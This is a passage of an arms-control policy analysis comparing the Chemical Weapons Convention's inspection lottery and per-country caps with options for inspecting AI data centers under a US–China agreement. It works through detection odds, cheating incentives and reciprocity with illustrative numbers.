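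How much this matters depends on the technology and the country. Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) to contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are fixed, visible and fairly easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centers between the two because they are easy to see but have both civilian and military uses.

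Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a state less if it has a free press and the sites belong to civilian companies. By that standard, a typical visit might expose less about the United States than about China, where the government keeps more secret. Each visit could then burden China more, even though the United States would host many more of them. The opposite could be true of commercial secrets, because the leading American companies may have more that a rival would want to copy. Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't settle this, because it includes only secrets that would change how the two sides would fare in a conflict. The theft of an AI model could do that and also cost its owner a great deal of money.

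### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, proposed in August 2026 that the monitoring system itself should separate evidence of compliance from other information, including secrets, a property he calls "filterability". Telling inspectors to ignore whatever else they see would not be enough. The host should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on.

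The proposed agreement would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. A device inside the data center could examine detailed records of what the chips did and report only whether an undeclared run above the limit had taken place. In the example above, this might let the defense ministry prove that its 2.16 million chip-hours included no such run without revealing what they were used for. But it would also put a device approved by both governments next to military computers, which neither government would accept easily.

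Daley acknowledges that it is conjecture whether such a system could hold out against a hostile state, and the research he cites on revealing as little as possible covers only six narrow tasks. Rules for the monitoring system also can't stop intelligence agencies from combining its reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. Several years of compliance reports could reveal how often a company runs large experiments, even if a single report gives away little. The host also has to consider what a rival with better AI might later learn from the same data.

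Better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. If governments fear that a rival can extract secrets from harmless-looking data, they will provide less of it. The other side then becomes less certain about compliance and demands more access, which makes the original fear worse. Daley proposes measures such as limits on how long inspectors keep data and joint tests of how much a system leaks, but he expects them to slow this cycle rather than end it. He also assumes that both countries want early warning of each other's AI progress. A country that expected its lead to become permanent might not accept even well-filtered monitoring.

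### Whether remote monitoring lowers the burden

Remote monitoring with cameras and sensors might expose fewer secrets and interrupt less work than visits do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that inspectors from international institutions, such as the IAEA, use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom one party sends to another.

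This shows that remote monitoring is an established practice, but not that it reduces the burden, because the study didn't measure what hosts spent or revealed. International bodies also tend to monitor different things from the two-country treaties, which may explain some of the difference. With only 99 arrangements, a few treaties could change the ratio considerably.

The IAEA keeps cameras and seals at nuclear sites permanently and still carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, which suggests that cameras don't eliminate visits. It might need even more visits without the equipment.

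Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make continuous monitoring the main way to verify an AI agreement and use on-site inspections mostly as a backup. Their network would draw on electricity data, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing use. Unusual readings could automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another of cheating. That would help when the suspected country has powerful allies, but it could also lead to unnecessary visits. If the system checked 100 data centers once a day and wrongly flagged one reading in a thousand, inspectors would have to follow up about 37 false alarms a year.

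The equipment would also add expenses that visits don't. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add network taps and sensors to existing data centers, but the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Checking the sensors' readings would probably require separate computing clusters that both sides trust. If an agreement relied on security features inside the chips, operators might have to replace chips that lack them. Most of these expenses would fall on the countries with the most chips, even if every member shared the inspectors' salaries.

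The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that a host might deceive monitoring equipment inside a chemical plant, but it thought limited use of such equipment alongside visits could make the visits less intrusive. It seems sensible to expect the same for AI. Although someone would still have to check its seal for tampering, a sealed camera might save inspectors from recounting thousands of chips on each visit.

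Remote monitoring would probably mean fewer visits, fewer inspector-days and less disruption once technicians had installed the equipment, but the host country would pay more at the start and be observed continuously. During a chemical inspection, a company can clear papers from an office or cover a machine until the inspectors leave, but a data center could not do that every day for years. A government that worried mainly about disruption might gladly accept sensors, while one that worried mainly about secrecy might prefer more visits because each visit ends.

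## How the Chemical Weapons Convention distributes and caps inspections

A country's inspection burden depends on how many visits it receives as well as the cost of each one. For the chemical industry, the number of visits depends on how the OPCW picks about 200 sites a year from more than 5,000. Most of these sites are ordinary plants called "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which the OPCW selects by weighted lottery. Countries with more plants can expect more visits, but not in proportion, and the treaty limits how many any one country can receive.

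### How many sites the OPCW inspects

By the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared 5,502 industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were open to routine inspection (OPCW, 2025).

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Countries with sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 229 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 24 | 42 | 755 |
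| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 31 | 10 | 98 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 80 | 137 | 1,141 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 80 | 200 | 2,223 |

Nearly nine in ten of the sites open to inspection were other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), but inspectors visited only about 3% of them in 2024. At that rate, more than thirty years would pass between visits to the average plant. Inspectors visited 18% of Schedule 2 sites and 39% of Schedule 1 facilities. An inspection took about eight inspector-days at an OCPF, 18 at a Schedule 2 site and 21 at a Schedule 1 facility.

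The OPCW now carries out fewer industry inspections than it used to. It completed 241 every year from 2015 to 2019, then about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The number rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024, and the budget for 2026 pays for 210. Some members want more inspections. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports a return to 241.

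The OPCW increasingly saves money by sending a team to more than one site on the same trip. It made 54 such trips in 2024, 42 of them within one country. The host government still has to receive every inspection.

### How the OPCW chooses a plant

The process starts with governments declaring their chemical production sites. The usual threshold is 200 tonnes a year, but the treaty's verification annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets a lower one of 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which also occur in nerve agents or mustard gas. Governments don't have to declare sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. A site declared only because of the lower threshold is not open to routine inspection unless one of its plants made more than 200 tonnes of such a chemical.

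The OPCW chooses sites before the inspection year begins. For 2022, it used the declarations it had on 5 November 2021. A late declaration can keep a site out of the draw, and in 2024 about a quarter of the 102 governments that reported on their past activities missed the deadline. An inaccurate declaration can send inspectors to a plant that does not qualify for inspection, and they made three such visits in 2024.

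Under the treaty, the OPCW must choose OCPFs for inspection at random, weighted by three factors. The first is "equitable geographical distribution of inspections", which the treaty doesn't define. It could mean an equal number of visits per country or an equal chance for every plant, which would produce very different results. The second factor is what the OPCW knows about each site. The third is proposals from member states, but the members have never agreed on how to make them, so the OPCW leaves this factor out. For that reason, the OPCW still described its method as interim in 2023, more than a decade after introducing it.

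The details of the method come from the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011). Each site first gets a relevance score, which estimates how much it matters to a ban on chemical weapons. The score combines five factors:

- **Plants:** the number of plants at the site that make organic chemicals covered by the declaration.
- **Output:** a weight of 3 for sites that make 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 for smaller or larger sites.
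- **Elements:** a weight of 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and 1 if none does.
- **Products:** a weight of 1, 3 or 7, depending on the type of product. The OPCW revised these weights in 2011 to reflect what inspectors had found at the sites.
- **Time since the last inspection:** a weight of 0.2 for a site inspected two years earlier, rising to 1 after ten years.

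The largest producers therefore get no extra weight for their size, presumably because a very large plant tends to make one bulk product and would be harder to convert than a medium-sized plant that switches between products.

The OPCW then divides each country's uninspected OCPFs into three equal groups by score. It combines the top groups from all countries into one pool, and does the same with the middle and bottom groups. Plants already inspected go into a separate pool for repeat inspections. Under the 2011 plan, 85% of first-time inspections would come from the top pool, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom. The OPCW described this as a balance between targeting and deterrence. Inspectors would spend most of their time at the plants that mattered most, but no company could rule out a visit.

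Ranking plants within each country also helps spread inspections across countries. A plant enters the top pool if its score is in the top third for its own country, even if that score would rank low in another. In 2022, 14% of the plants in that pool scored below 10, while the pool's median score was 55.

### How the lottery favours smaller countries

The next step is a random draw from each pool. Before drawing, the OPCW gives every country two sets of points:

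Geographical points = 1 + ½ × √(number of the country's sites in the pool)

Technical points = 1 + ½ × √(sum of those sites' relevance scores)

The OPCW calculates each country's share of all the geographical points and its share of all the technical points. The average of the two shares is the chance that any one draw will fall on that country. Within the country, the OPCW divides the geographical share equally among the sites in the pool and the technical share in proportion to their scores. A site's chance of being drawn is the average of its two portions.

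The square roots shift inspections substantially toward countries with few sites. Suppose a pool contains sites in only two countries, one with 4 sites and the other with 400, and that the average score is 50 in both. The small country gets 2 geographical points and about 8 technical points, while the large one gets 11 and about 72. The small country's chance of selection in each draw is about 13%, although it has 1% of the sites. In ten draws, it could expect 1.3 inspections and the large country 8.7. If every site had the same chance, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 9.9.

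A plant site in the small country would be about fifteen times as likely to be selected for inspection as one in the large country. The large country would have a hundred times as many sites but receive only about seven times as many inspections, even before the OPCW applied any cap.

The same formula does less to spread visits among countries of similar size. A country with 400 sites would get 11 geographical points and one with 100 would get 6, so four times the sites would bring slightly less than twice the points. Two large countries can therefore expect fairly similar numbers of inspections even if one has many more sites.

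### The cap on each country

After the draw, the OPCW checks the result against each country's annual limit. Paragraph 13 of Part IX of the verification annex sets this limit at "three plus 5 per cent of the total number of plant sites declared", or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. The total includes both OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites, and inspections at either count towards the limit. The annex repeats the limit in its part on Schedule 3 sites.

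For a country with *n* declared sites, the limit is 3 + 0.05*n* until that figure reaches 20:

3 + 0.05*n* = 20, so *n* = 17 ÷ 0.05 = 340

A country with 340 sites and one with 3,000 may therefore each receive up to 20 inspections a year. The table shows the effect on coverage, the share of declared sites that inspectors could visit in a year. It rounds the limits down to whole inspections and assumes that no site receives two.

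| Declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | Most inspections allowed | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 200 | 13 | 6.5% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

A country's inspection limit rises by one for every 20 additional sites until it has 340 sites, and does not rise after that. If its chemical industry doubles from 1,000 sites to 2,000, the limit stays the same, and the chance of an inspection at each site may halve.

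The treaty also limits any one OCPF or Schedule 3 site to two inspections a year under each set of rules. This mostly protects companies, but it can also protect a country with very few sites. A country with one OCPF and no Schedule 3 sites can receive at most two of these inspections a year, even though the national formula would allow three.

The country cap doesn't apply to inspections of Schedule 1 facilities or Schedule 2 sites, where the risk is generally greater. It doesn't cover challenge inspections either, although no member requested one in 2024. When the OPCW decides how often to return to a Schedule 2 site, it has to consider the chemicals, the plant and the results of earlier inspections.

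The treaty therefore allows a country to receive more than 20 industry inspections in a year. India received 22 in 2023. If the OPCW kept to the cap, at least two of those were at Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 sites.

In 2024, the two uncapped types accounted for 53 of the 200 industry inspections but 44% of the inspector-days, so the cap covered little more than half of the inspectors' time on site.

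### What happened in the plan for 2022

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) details how these rules worked together in the plan for 2022, not in the inspections that took place. The 2022 budget allowed 110 OCPF inspections, but the OPCW analyzed a plan for 162 so that it could compare the results with those for 2021. A plan for 110 would probably have reached fewer countries, and fewer of them would have hit their limits.

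Seventy-nine countries had at least one industrial site open to inspection. Under the larger plan, 41 of them were due at least one OCPF inspection that year, and one more was due only industry inspections of other types. These 42 countries were 53% of the total. In 2011 the Executive Council approved a guideline calling for inspections in at least 50% of such countries, and preferably 60%, so the plan met the minimum but not the preferred level.

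The uninspected plants were mostly in a few countries. Three-quarters of the countries had three or fewer in the top pool, while four had between 50 and 350 each. The middle and bottom pools also had four countries in that range, probably the same four, because the OPCW divides each country's uninspected plants into thirds. A country with 350 in each pool would have had about 1,050 uninspected plants. At 20 inspections a year, the OPCW would need more than fifty years to visit all of them once, even if it never inspected a Schedule 3 site there or returned to a plant.

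These figures somewhat exaggerate how concentrated the chemical industry is, because they leave out plants that inspectors have already visited, and inspectors finish a small country's list much faster. The regional figures, which include all the OCPFs open to inspection, still show strong concentration.

| Regional group | Share of OCPFs open to inspection | Share of planned OCPF inspections, 2022 |
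|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59% | 51% |
| Western Europe and Others | 31% | 32% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 8% |
| Africa | 1% | 1% |

The Asian and Western groups together had about 90% of the sites and were due 83% of the inspections. The Asian group, which includes China and India, was due about 13 fewer inspections than its share of sites would have given it, while Eastern Europe and Latin America were due more than theirs. The Western group, which includes the United States, had nearly the same share of inspections as of sites, but the rules could still have moved inspections from the United States to smaller Western countries.

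The shifts between regions come from the lottery, which favours smaller countries, and from the cap. The OPCW has no separate mechanism for balancing regions.

Comparing the original draw with the final plan shows the effect of the cap on its own. When a country reached its limit, the OPCW gave the excess inspections to other countries, following the order of the draw. In the original draw, the correlation between a country's number of sites and its number of inspections was 0.98, where 1 would mean that inspections rose with sites in an exact straight line. After the OPCW reassigned the excess inspections, the correlation fell to 0.89. The final plans for 2020 and 2021 had correlations of 0.78 and 0.79.

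The correlation of 0.98 means that the number of inspections rose steadily with the number of sites. It would be just as high if each additional site brought only a small increase, so it doesn't mean that every plant had an equal chance of inspection. The fall to 0.89 is good evidence that the cap changed the distribution, but it is not enough to determine how many inspections moved or which countries lost them.

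Chance also made a considerable difference. In 2022, countries with 105 to 160 sites were due 2 to 9 inspections. Based on their OCPFs alone, their limits would have been 8 to 11, so the cap may sometimes affect countries well below the 340-site mark as well as the largest ones.

### Which countries have the most plants

The OPCW doesn't name the four countries with the large pools. Its report on 2024 counts sites by type, but under the treaty it sends the full lists to any member government that asks. China and the United States are probably among the four, since they have the world's two largest chemical industries. India is another likely candidate, given how many inspections it receives.

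Because of the cap, the number of inspections a country receives can be used to estimate the minimum number of sites it has declared. If, for example, 17 of India's 22 inspections in 2023 were at OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites, India must have declared at least 280 such sites, because a shorter list would have allowed fewer visits. The 17 is only illustrative, and the actual split between types could be different. The method can't distinguish a country with 340 sites from one with several times as many.

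The largest hosts will become more important as inspectors run out of uninspected plants elsewhere. By 2022, three-quarters of the countries had few or no uninspected OCPFs left, and the OPCW expected another 15 to reach that point within a few years, leaving only four or five with many. Because of the cap, the OPCW can't send all its teams to those countries, so it will have to make more repeat visits elsewhere or carry out fewer inspections.

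Some governments objected that inspectors were returning to the same plants too soon, and in 2019 the OPCW changed its method to make this less likely. The number of countries due for inspection had been falling since 2016, but it rose to 46 in the plan for 2020. Some sites fall into more than one category. Since 2014, if inspectors have visited such a site under one category, the OPCW has counted it as already inspected when drawing OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites.

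### What the OPCW gives up to spread inspections

Spreading the visits means inspectors spend less time at the plants they consider most relevant. Plants with scores of 100 or more made up 22% of the OCPFs open to inspection in 2022 and were due 40% of the inspections. The method favoured them, but less than the OPCW had intended; in 2011, it had expected them to receive 54%.

Some of the difference went to low-scoring plants in the top pool. Plants with scores below 10 made up 14% of that pool in 2022 but 25% of the plants chosen from it. One likely reason is that many were in small countries, where each plant has a much better chance of being drawn. The OPCW found that a plant's score had little effect on its chances once it was in a pool.

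This loss may be acceptable for chemical plants because routine inspections there mainly deter cheating and check declarations. In 2024, inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance. They found issues needing further attention in 11 of the 200 inspections, and in 108 they recommended that the government add information to its declarations. Inspecting a low-scoring plant in a country that inspectors seldom visit can be a reasonable way to improve that country's reporting.

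### How different chemical plants and data centers are

Chemical inspections reach many countries partly because many countries have chemical plants and partly because the OPCW's rules deliberately spread the visits. The plants are concentrated, but far less than AI compute is. The Asian group has 59% of OCPFs, divided among many countries, while the United States alone has an estimated 72% of AI compute.

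The cap also prevents any country from receiving a very large share of the inspections it covers. In 2024, the OPCW carried out 147 inspections at OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites. If the United States and China had each received the maximum of 20, they would together have hosted 27% of these inspections. If inspectors chose data centers in proportion to compute, the two countries would host 82% of the inspections.

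The OPCW can tolerate this cap because its coverage is low everywhere. A country with 1,000 plants and 20 inspections has 2% coverage, a little below the worldwide average of about 3% for OCPFs. The OPCW can also send the displaced inspectors to other plants, which are spread across 80 countries. The same limit would reduce coverage much more for an inspectorate that needed to visit most of a country's sites each year.

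## What per-country caps would do in an AI agreement

Suppose an agreement covers 250 declared data centers, with 150 in the United States, 60 in China and two in each of 20 other countries. The inspectorate can carry out 50 routine inspections a year and visits no site twice in the same year. These numbers are not estimates, but they make the effect of a cap easy to calculate.

If inspectors chose sites at random without a cap, every site would have a one-in-five chance of being inspected each year. On average, the United States would receive 30 inspections a year, China 12 and the other countries 8 between them.

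The CWC formula limits a country to three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20 inspections. The United States could receive at most 10 inspections (3 + 7.5, rounded down) and China at most 6 (3 + 3). The remaining 34 inspections would go to the 20 small countries, which have only 16% of the sites.

| | Declared sites | Visits without a cap | Visits with the CWC cap | Coverage with the cap |
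|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 | 30 | 10 | 6.7% |
| China | 60 | 12 | 6 | 10% |
| 20 other countries | 40 | 8 | 34 | 85% |

The cap would reduce the American and Chinese share of inspections from 84% to 32%. It would also mean that a larger inspectorate added little, because inspectors, unlike the OPCW's, would run out of sites they were allowed to inspect. If the members doubled the budget to 100 inspections, inspectors could carry out only 56: 10 in the United States, 6 in China and one at each of the 40 other sites.

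### The cost to detection

Suppose one American site is violating the agreement. With the cap, it has a 10 in 150 chance of a visit each year. If each year's draw is independent, the chance of at least one visit in five years is:

1 − (140/150)⁵ ≈ 29%

For a violating site in China, the cap would lower the chance of being inspected at least once in five years from about 67%, or 1 − (4/5)⁵, to 41%.

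Inspectors may also visit a site and miss the violation. If they recognized it half the time, the chance of catching the American site within five years would be about 16%.

The inspectorate could reach slightly more sites by not returning to any of them until it had visited them all. It would then inspect 50 of the 150 American sites, or 33%, in five years. But the operators of those 50 sites would know that their next routine inspection was years away.

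Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a violation spread over several sites. If 10 American sites took part, 10 visits a year would give about a 51% chance of reaching at least one of them, compared with 90% for 30 visits. Inspectors would still have to notice unexplained chip time at a site that could not have carried out the forbidden run alone.

How much deterrence a low chance provides depends on the stakes. Suppose a cheater gains *G* if nobody finds out and loses *L* if caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*. Cheating is a bad bet only if:

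*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

If every visit uncovered the violation, *p* would be 1/15 for one year under the cap and 1/5 without it. To deter a violation, the loss would have to be more than 14 times the gain under the cap, and more than four times the gain without it. A company that risked losing its licence for a small saving might be deterred at either rate, but a government that expected a forbidden model to give it a lasting military lead might not be deterred at 1/15.

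### Why a low rate may work for chemical plants

The OPCW visits only about 3% of ordinary chemical plants a year, less than half the American rate in the example. It can accept this low rate partly because its inspections, as the UK government (2016) tells companies, are essentially checks on declarations. Visiting 137 of several thousand plants is a good way to judge how accurate declarations are in general, because the plants inspectors don't visit are probably much like the ones they do.

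Random visits are a poor way to find a single violator. This is less of a problem for the OPCW, because a government that wanted chemical weapons would also have to obtain ingredients, fill munitions and store them. Each step might attract attention even if inspectors never visited the plant.

Data centers that can train the most advanced models are less interchangeable. Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies could train models at the largest scale, and only once or twice a year. Each run would take months and use a large fraction of the company's computing power. Clean reports from a hundred smaller data centers would be little evidence of whether one of these companies was cheating, and inspectors who missed one site could miss the most important violation.

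A visit would also have to come at the right time to catch a forbidden run in progress. If the run lasted three months, an American site under the cap would have about a 1.7% chance of a visit during it (10/150 × 3/12). Even if inspectors visited every site once a year at a random time, the chance would be 25%. A later visit could still uncover the run if the site's records were complete and the operator couldn't alter them.

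A strict limit on training would make inspections even harder to time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to perform that many. At the same efficiency, a data center with 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. Inspectors who came once a year, or even once a week, would almost certainly miss such a run.

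How many misses are acceptable depends partly on the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They compare the danger of a single country outside the treaty building it to the danger of a mass nuclear exchange. Anyone who agrees would find a 29% chance of a visit in five years far too low.

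A low rate might be enough for a more modest rule, such as Baker and colleagues' example of requiring developers to test whether new models make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. If the rule required tests only before public release, inspectors would learn of a model from its release and wouldn't have to find it by visiting data centers at random.

A cap on visits would also do less damage if inspectors had other sources of information, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer could mean the chip was busy with an unreported run. A cap wouldn't limit these checks unless the agreement counted them as inspections.

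### A cap in a published draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap challenge inspections at 20 a year for each member, but it sets no such limit on routine verification. It would require continuous on-site checks at every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. These checks could use inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic, among other methods.

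This is the reverse of the CWC, which caps routine inspections at ordinary chemical plants and leaves challenge inspections uncapped. Both treaties use the number 20, but Scher and colleagues describe the figures in their draft as best guesses that need further study.

Under the draft, any member could request a challenge inspection, but the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and both the host and the requesting country would have to approve the team. At first, the council would consist only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The cap would therefore give them almost no extra protection. It would matter more to other members, which could not veto an inspection that the United States and China had agreed to.

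A host could also exploit a limit on challenge inspections. To protect one secret site, it might make several innocent ones look suspicious, hoping that other countries would use up their 20 inspections on them. But this would be risky, because the council could raise the limit by consensus and the suspicious activity would attract more intelligence gathering.

### Whether the arguments for caps hold up

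A cap makes planning easier. If the American government knew it would never host more than 10 routine inspections a year, it could hire and train escorts for 10. But a random draw is already fairly predictable. In the example without a cap, the United States would receive between 24 and 36 visits in about 19 years out of 20. A limit of 36 would let it plan nearly as well as a limit of 10, and inspectors would rarely lose a visit. A limit of 36 would mainly protect the United States from more inspections if the inspectorate grew. If members later paid for 200 inspections a year, its proportional share would be 120.

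A cap can also help a cheater by making inspections predictable. If the cap were ten visits a year and inspectors completed their tenth American visit in September, every operator in the country would know that no more were coming until January. The inspectorate could save a visit for December, but that would leave fewer for the earlier months. The CWC, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the OPCW to choose Schedule 2 sites so that no one can predict exactly when a site will be inspected.

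Another argument for caps is that rivals could use inspections to disrupt a country's industry or spy on it. To do so, a rival would need some control over where inspectors went, so a cap would add little protection if the inspectorate chose sites at random. Challenge inspections carry a greater risk of harassment because a government chooses the target. A cap makes more sense there, unless a veto already prevents this. Even then, limiting the number of visits would do little against large teams that stayed for weeks.

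A better reason to accept a cap is that the United States or China could refuse to join without one, and an agreement missing either country would leave out a large part of the world's AI development. If the United States would accept 10 inspections but not 30, a treaty with 10 might be the only one available. Ten inspections would probably be better than none, unless other countries treated 10 clean reports as proof that all 150 American sites were complying.

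But the two large hosts, the United States and China, would also be the countries most anxious to check on each other. The cap would spare the United States 20 visits and China only 6. It would also cut the chance of a visit to a violating site more sharply in the United States than in China. China would therefore avoid fewer visits than the United States and lose more information about the other country's compliance, so it might oppose a cap that the United States wanted.

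Nobody knows what either government would accept. Scher and colleagues assume that both would want a great deal of assurance. Under their draft agreement, medium-sized training runs could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approved them in writing. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, so their draft is better evidence of what they consider necessary than of what governments would agree to.

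### Incentives to add or move sites

Once a country reaches its cap, it can add data centers without receiving many more inspections. Under the CWC formula, the US limit in the example would stay at 10 until the United States had 160 sites, so nine new data centers could open without adding a visit. After 340 sites, the limit would stop rising, and every new site would lower the chance of a visit to the others.

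A government could get some of this effect without buying any chips if operators divided large campuses into several declared sites, because each visit would then cover less computing power. To prevent this, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit members from spreading chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible. Its technical body could also order a member to consolidate its chips in fewer places.

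The cap would make the United States attractive to a company that wanted to avoid inspectors. In the example, a new American site would have less than a 7% chance of a visit each year, compared with 85% for a site in one of the small countries. A rule meant to spread inspections could therefore encourage companies to concentrate their data centers even more in the United States.

Under the CWC formula, companies that left the United States for a country that inspectors seldom visit would usually make their sites more likely to be inspected. Suppose American companies moved 18 sites to one of the small countries. It would then have 20 sites and a limit of four visits, so inspectors could visit up to 20% of its sites a year, about three times the American rate.

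Moving abroad would make more sense if the agreement left the United States and China uncapped but allowed only two inspections a year in any other country. Coverage in the country with 20 sites would then be at most 10%, falling to 5% if the country built 20 more. Countries outside the agreement would be even more attractive because they would have no inspections. The draft by Scher and colleagues would normally prevent members from selling AI chips to such countries. Members would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within their own borders, and get the technical body's approval.

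These incentives probably wouldn't influence many honest companies. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $3.1 billion. A company investing that much would care much more about electricity, permits and customers than about a few days with inspectors.

The incentives could matter more for secret work, because a developer can move a computing job between existing data centers far more easily than it can move the chips. Under the rule of one visit per site, a government could use a site inspected in February for a forbidden run until December without worrying about another routine visit. Even a few repeat visits, chosen at random, would remove this certainty.

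### Other kinds of cap

A cap on inspector-days would reflect the host's burden better than a cap on visits, but it would give inspectors a reason to avoid large sites. Suppose the United States accepted 100 inspector-days a year, and a small data center took 8 to inspect while a large one took 40. Inspectors could visit twelve small sites or two large ones. The cap would also rule out permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite the two resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at each commercial nuclear power plant as a precedent for continuous monitoring. Keeping two inspectors at one data center all year would use 730 inspector-days.

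A limit on visits per site would protect each operator from constant interruption without restricting the national total much. The CWC allows at most two routine inspections a year at each Schedule 2 site, and the OPCW decides how often to return based on risk. An AI inspectorate could judge risk by the number of chips, the speed of the connections between them and whether the site had trained leading models before. With a limit of two visits a year per site, the 150 American sites could receive up to 300 inspections a year, so the budget would limit inspections much more than the cap would.

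A cap per company would restrict inspections at the largest companies, which most need checking, and leave smaller ones almost unaffected. Belfield argues that international rules on the most advanced AI can focus on 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies. Five American companies own over 70% of the computing power of the leading AI chips. If inspectors could visit each only three times a year, they could make at most 15 visits a year to all five, however many data centers the companies built.

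The cap could instead rise with a country's computing power. Suppose the sites in the example held 20 million H100-equivalents, divided according to Epoch AI's estimated shares, and each country could receive one visit for every 400,000. The limit would be 36 visits for the United States and 5 for China. The other countries could receive 9 between them, or about one each every two years. New data centers would then bring new inspections, and splitting a campus would no longer reduce the share of computing power that inspectors could check.

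Computing power would be hard to measure. China plausibly has about 1.7 to 3 million H100-equivalents, so its limit could be anywhere from four to seven visits. China could also lower its limit by failing to declare some of its chips. The ratio would also need regular adjustment. If computing power doubled every nine months, the American limit would rise from 36 visits to 576 in three years. Negotiators could avoid this by basing each limit on a country's share of the world total.

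Finally, an agreement could exempt the largest sites from the cap, much as the CWC exempts its higher-risk facilities. Suppose inspectors visited the ten largest American sites and the two largest Chinese sites every year and applied the CWC formula to the rest. The formula would allow 10 more visits in the United States and 5 more in China, leaving 23 of the 50 visits for other countries. The table compares this option with the others, assuming inspectors use all 50.

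| Rule | US visits | Chinese visits | Visits elsewhere | Yearly chance of a visit at a typical US site | Yearly chance at one of the ten largest US sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 30 | 12 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| CWC formula | 10 | 6 | 34 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Cap based on computing power | 36 | 5 | 9 | 24% | 24% |
| CWC formula, largest sites exempt | 20 | 7 | 23 | 7.1% | 100% |

Exempting the largest sites from the cap looks like the best compromise of the four. The United States would host a third fewer inspections than without a cap, but inspectors would be certain to visit the sites best suited to an enormous training run. A company could respond by building data centers just below the size limit or spreading a run over several smaller ones. Belfield acknowledges that rules aimed at a few giant projects would make less sense if developers became better at training models across many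 sites.

Annual visits would leave plenty of time for a three-month run between inspections. Quarterly visits to the twelve exempt sites would use 48 of the 50 inspections, so the inspectorate would need either a much larger budget or monitoring equipment left at those sites between visits.

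## What reciprocity between the United States and China could mean

Under all four of these rules, the United States would host more inspections than China. The narrowest gap is 10 in the United States and 6 in China, and the widest is 36 and 5. American negotiators might call this one-sided and demand reciprocity. Both governments would then have to agree on what should be equal, which could be the number of visits, the coverage, the number of visits relative to each country's compute, or the secrets each country exposes.

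Without a cap, the United States, with 150 declared sites, and China, with 60, would together receive 42 of the 50 inspections in the invented agreement. The table shows how those 42 inspections would be divided under each of the first three meanings of reciprocity. The last two columns are based on an assumed world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, divided among countries in the shares Epoch AI estimates and spread evenly over each country's sites. Each American site would then hold 96,000 H100-equivalents and each Chinese site about 33,000.

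| What is equal | US visits | Chinese visits | US coverage | Chinese coverage | Compute at visited US sites | Compute at visited Chinese sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of visits | 21 | 21 | 14% | 35% | 2.0 million | 0.7 million |
| Coverage | 30 | 12 | 20% | 20% | 2.9 million | 0.4 million |
| Visits relative to compute | 37 | 5 | 25% | 8% | 3.6 million | 0.2 million |

Equal numbers of visits produce equal coverage only if both countries have the same number of sites, and equal coverage matches the balance of compute only if their sites have the same average size. In the example, the United States has more sites and larger ones, so the three approaches give very different results. Dividing visits in proportion to compute is the most lopsided. The United States would receive seven times as many visits as China, and its sites hold nearly three times as much compute on average,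 so inspectors would see about 21 times as much compute there as in China.

The choice also affects how likely a violating site is to be visited. With 21 visits in each country, a violating site would have an 88% chance of at least one visit in five years if it were in China and a 53% chance if it were in the United States. If visits were instead divided in proportion to compute, the chance would fall to 35% in China and rise to 76% in the United States.

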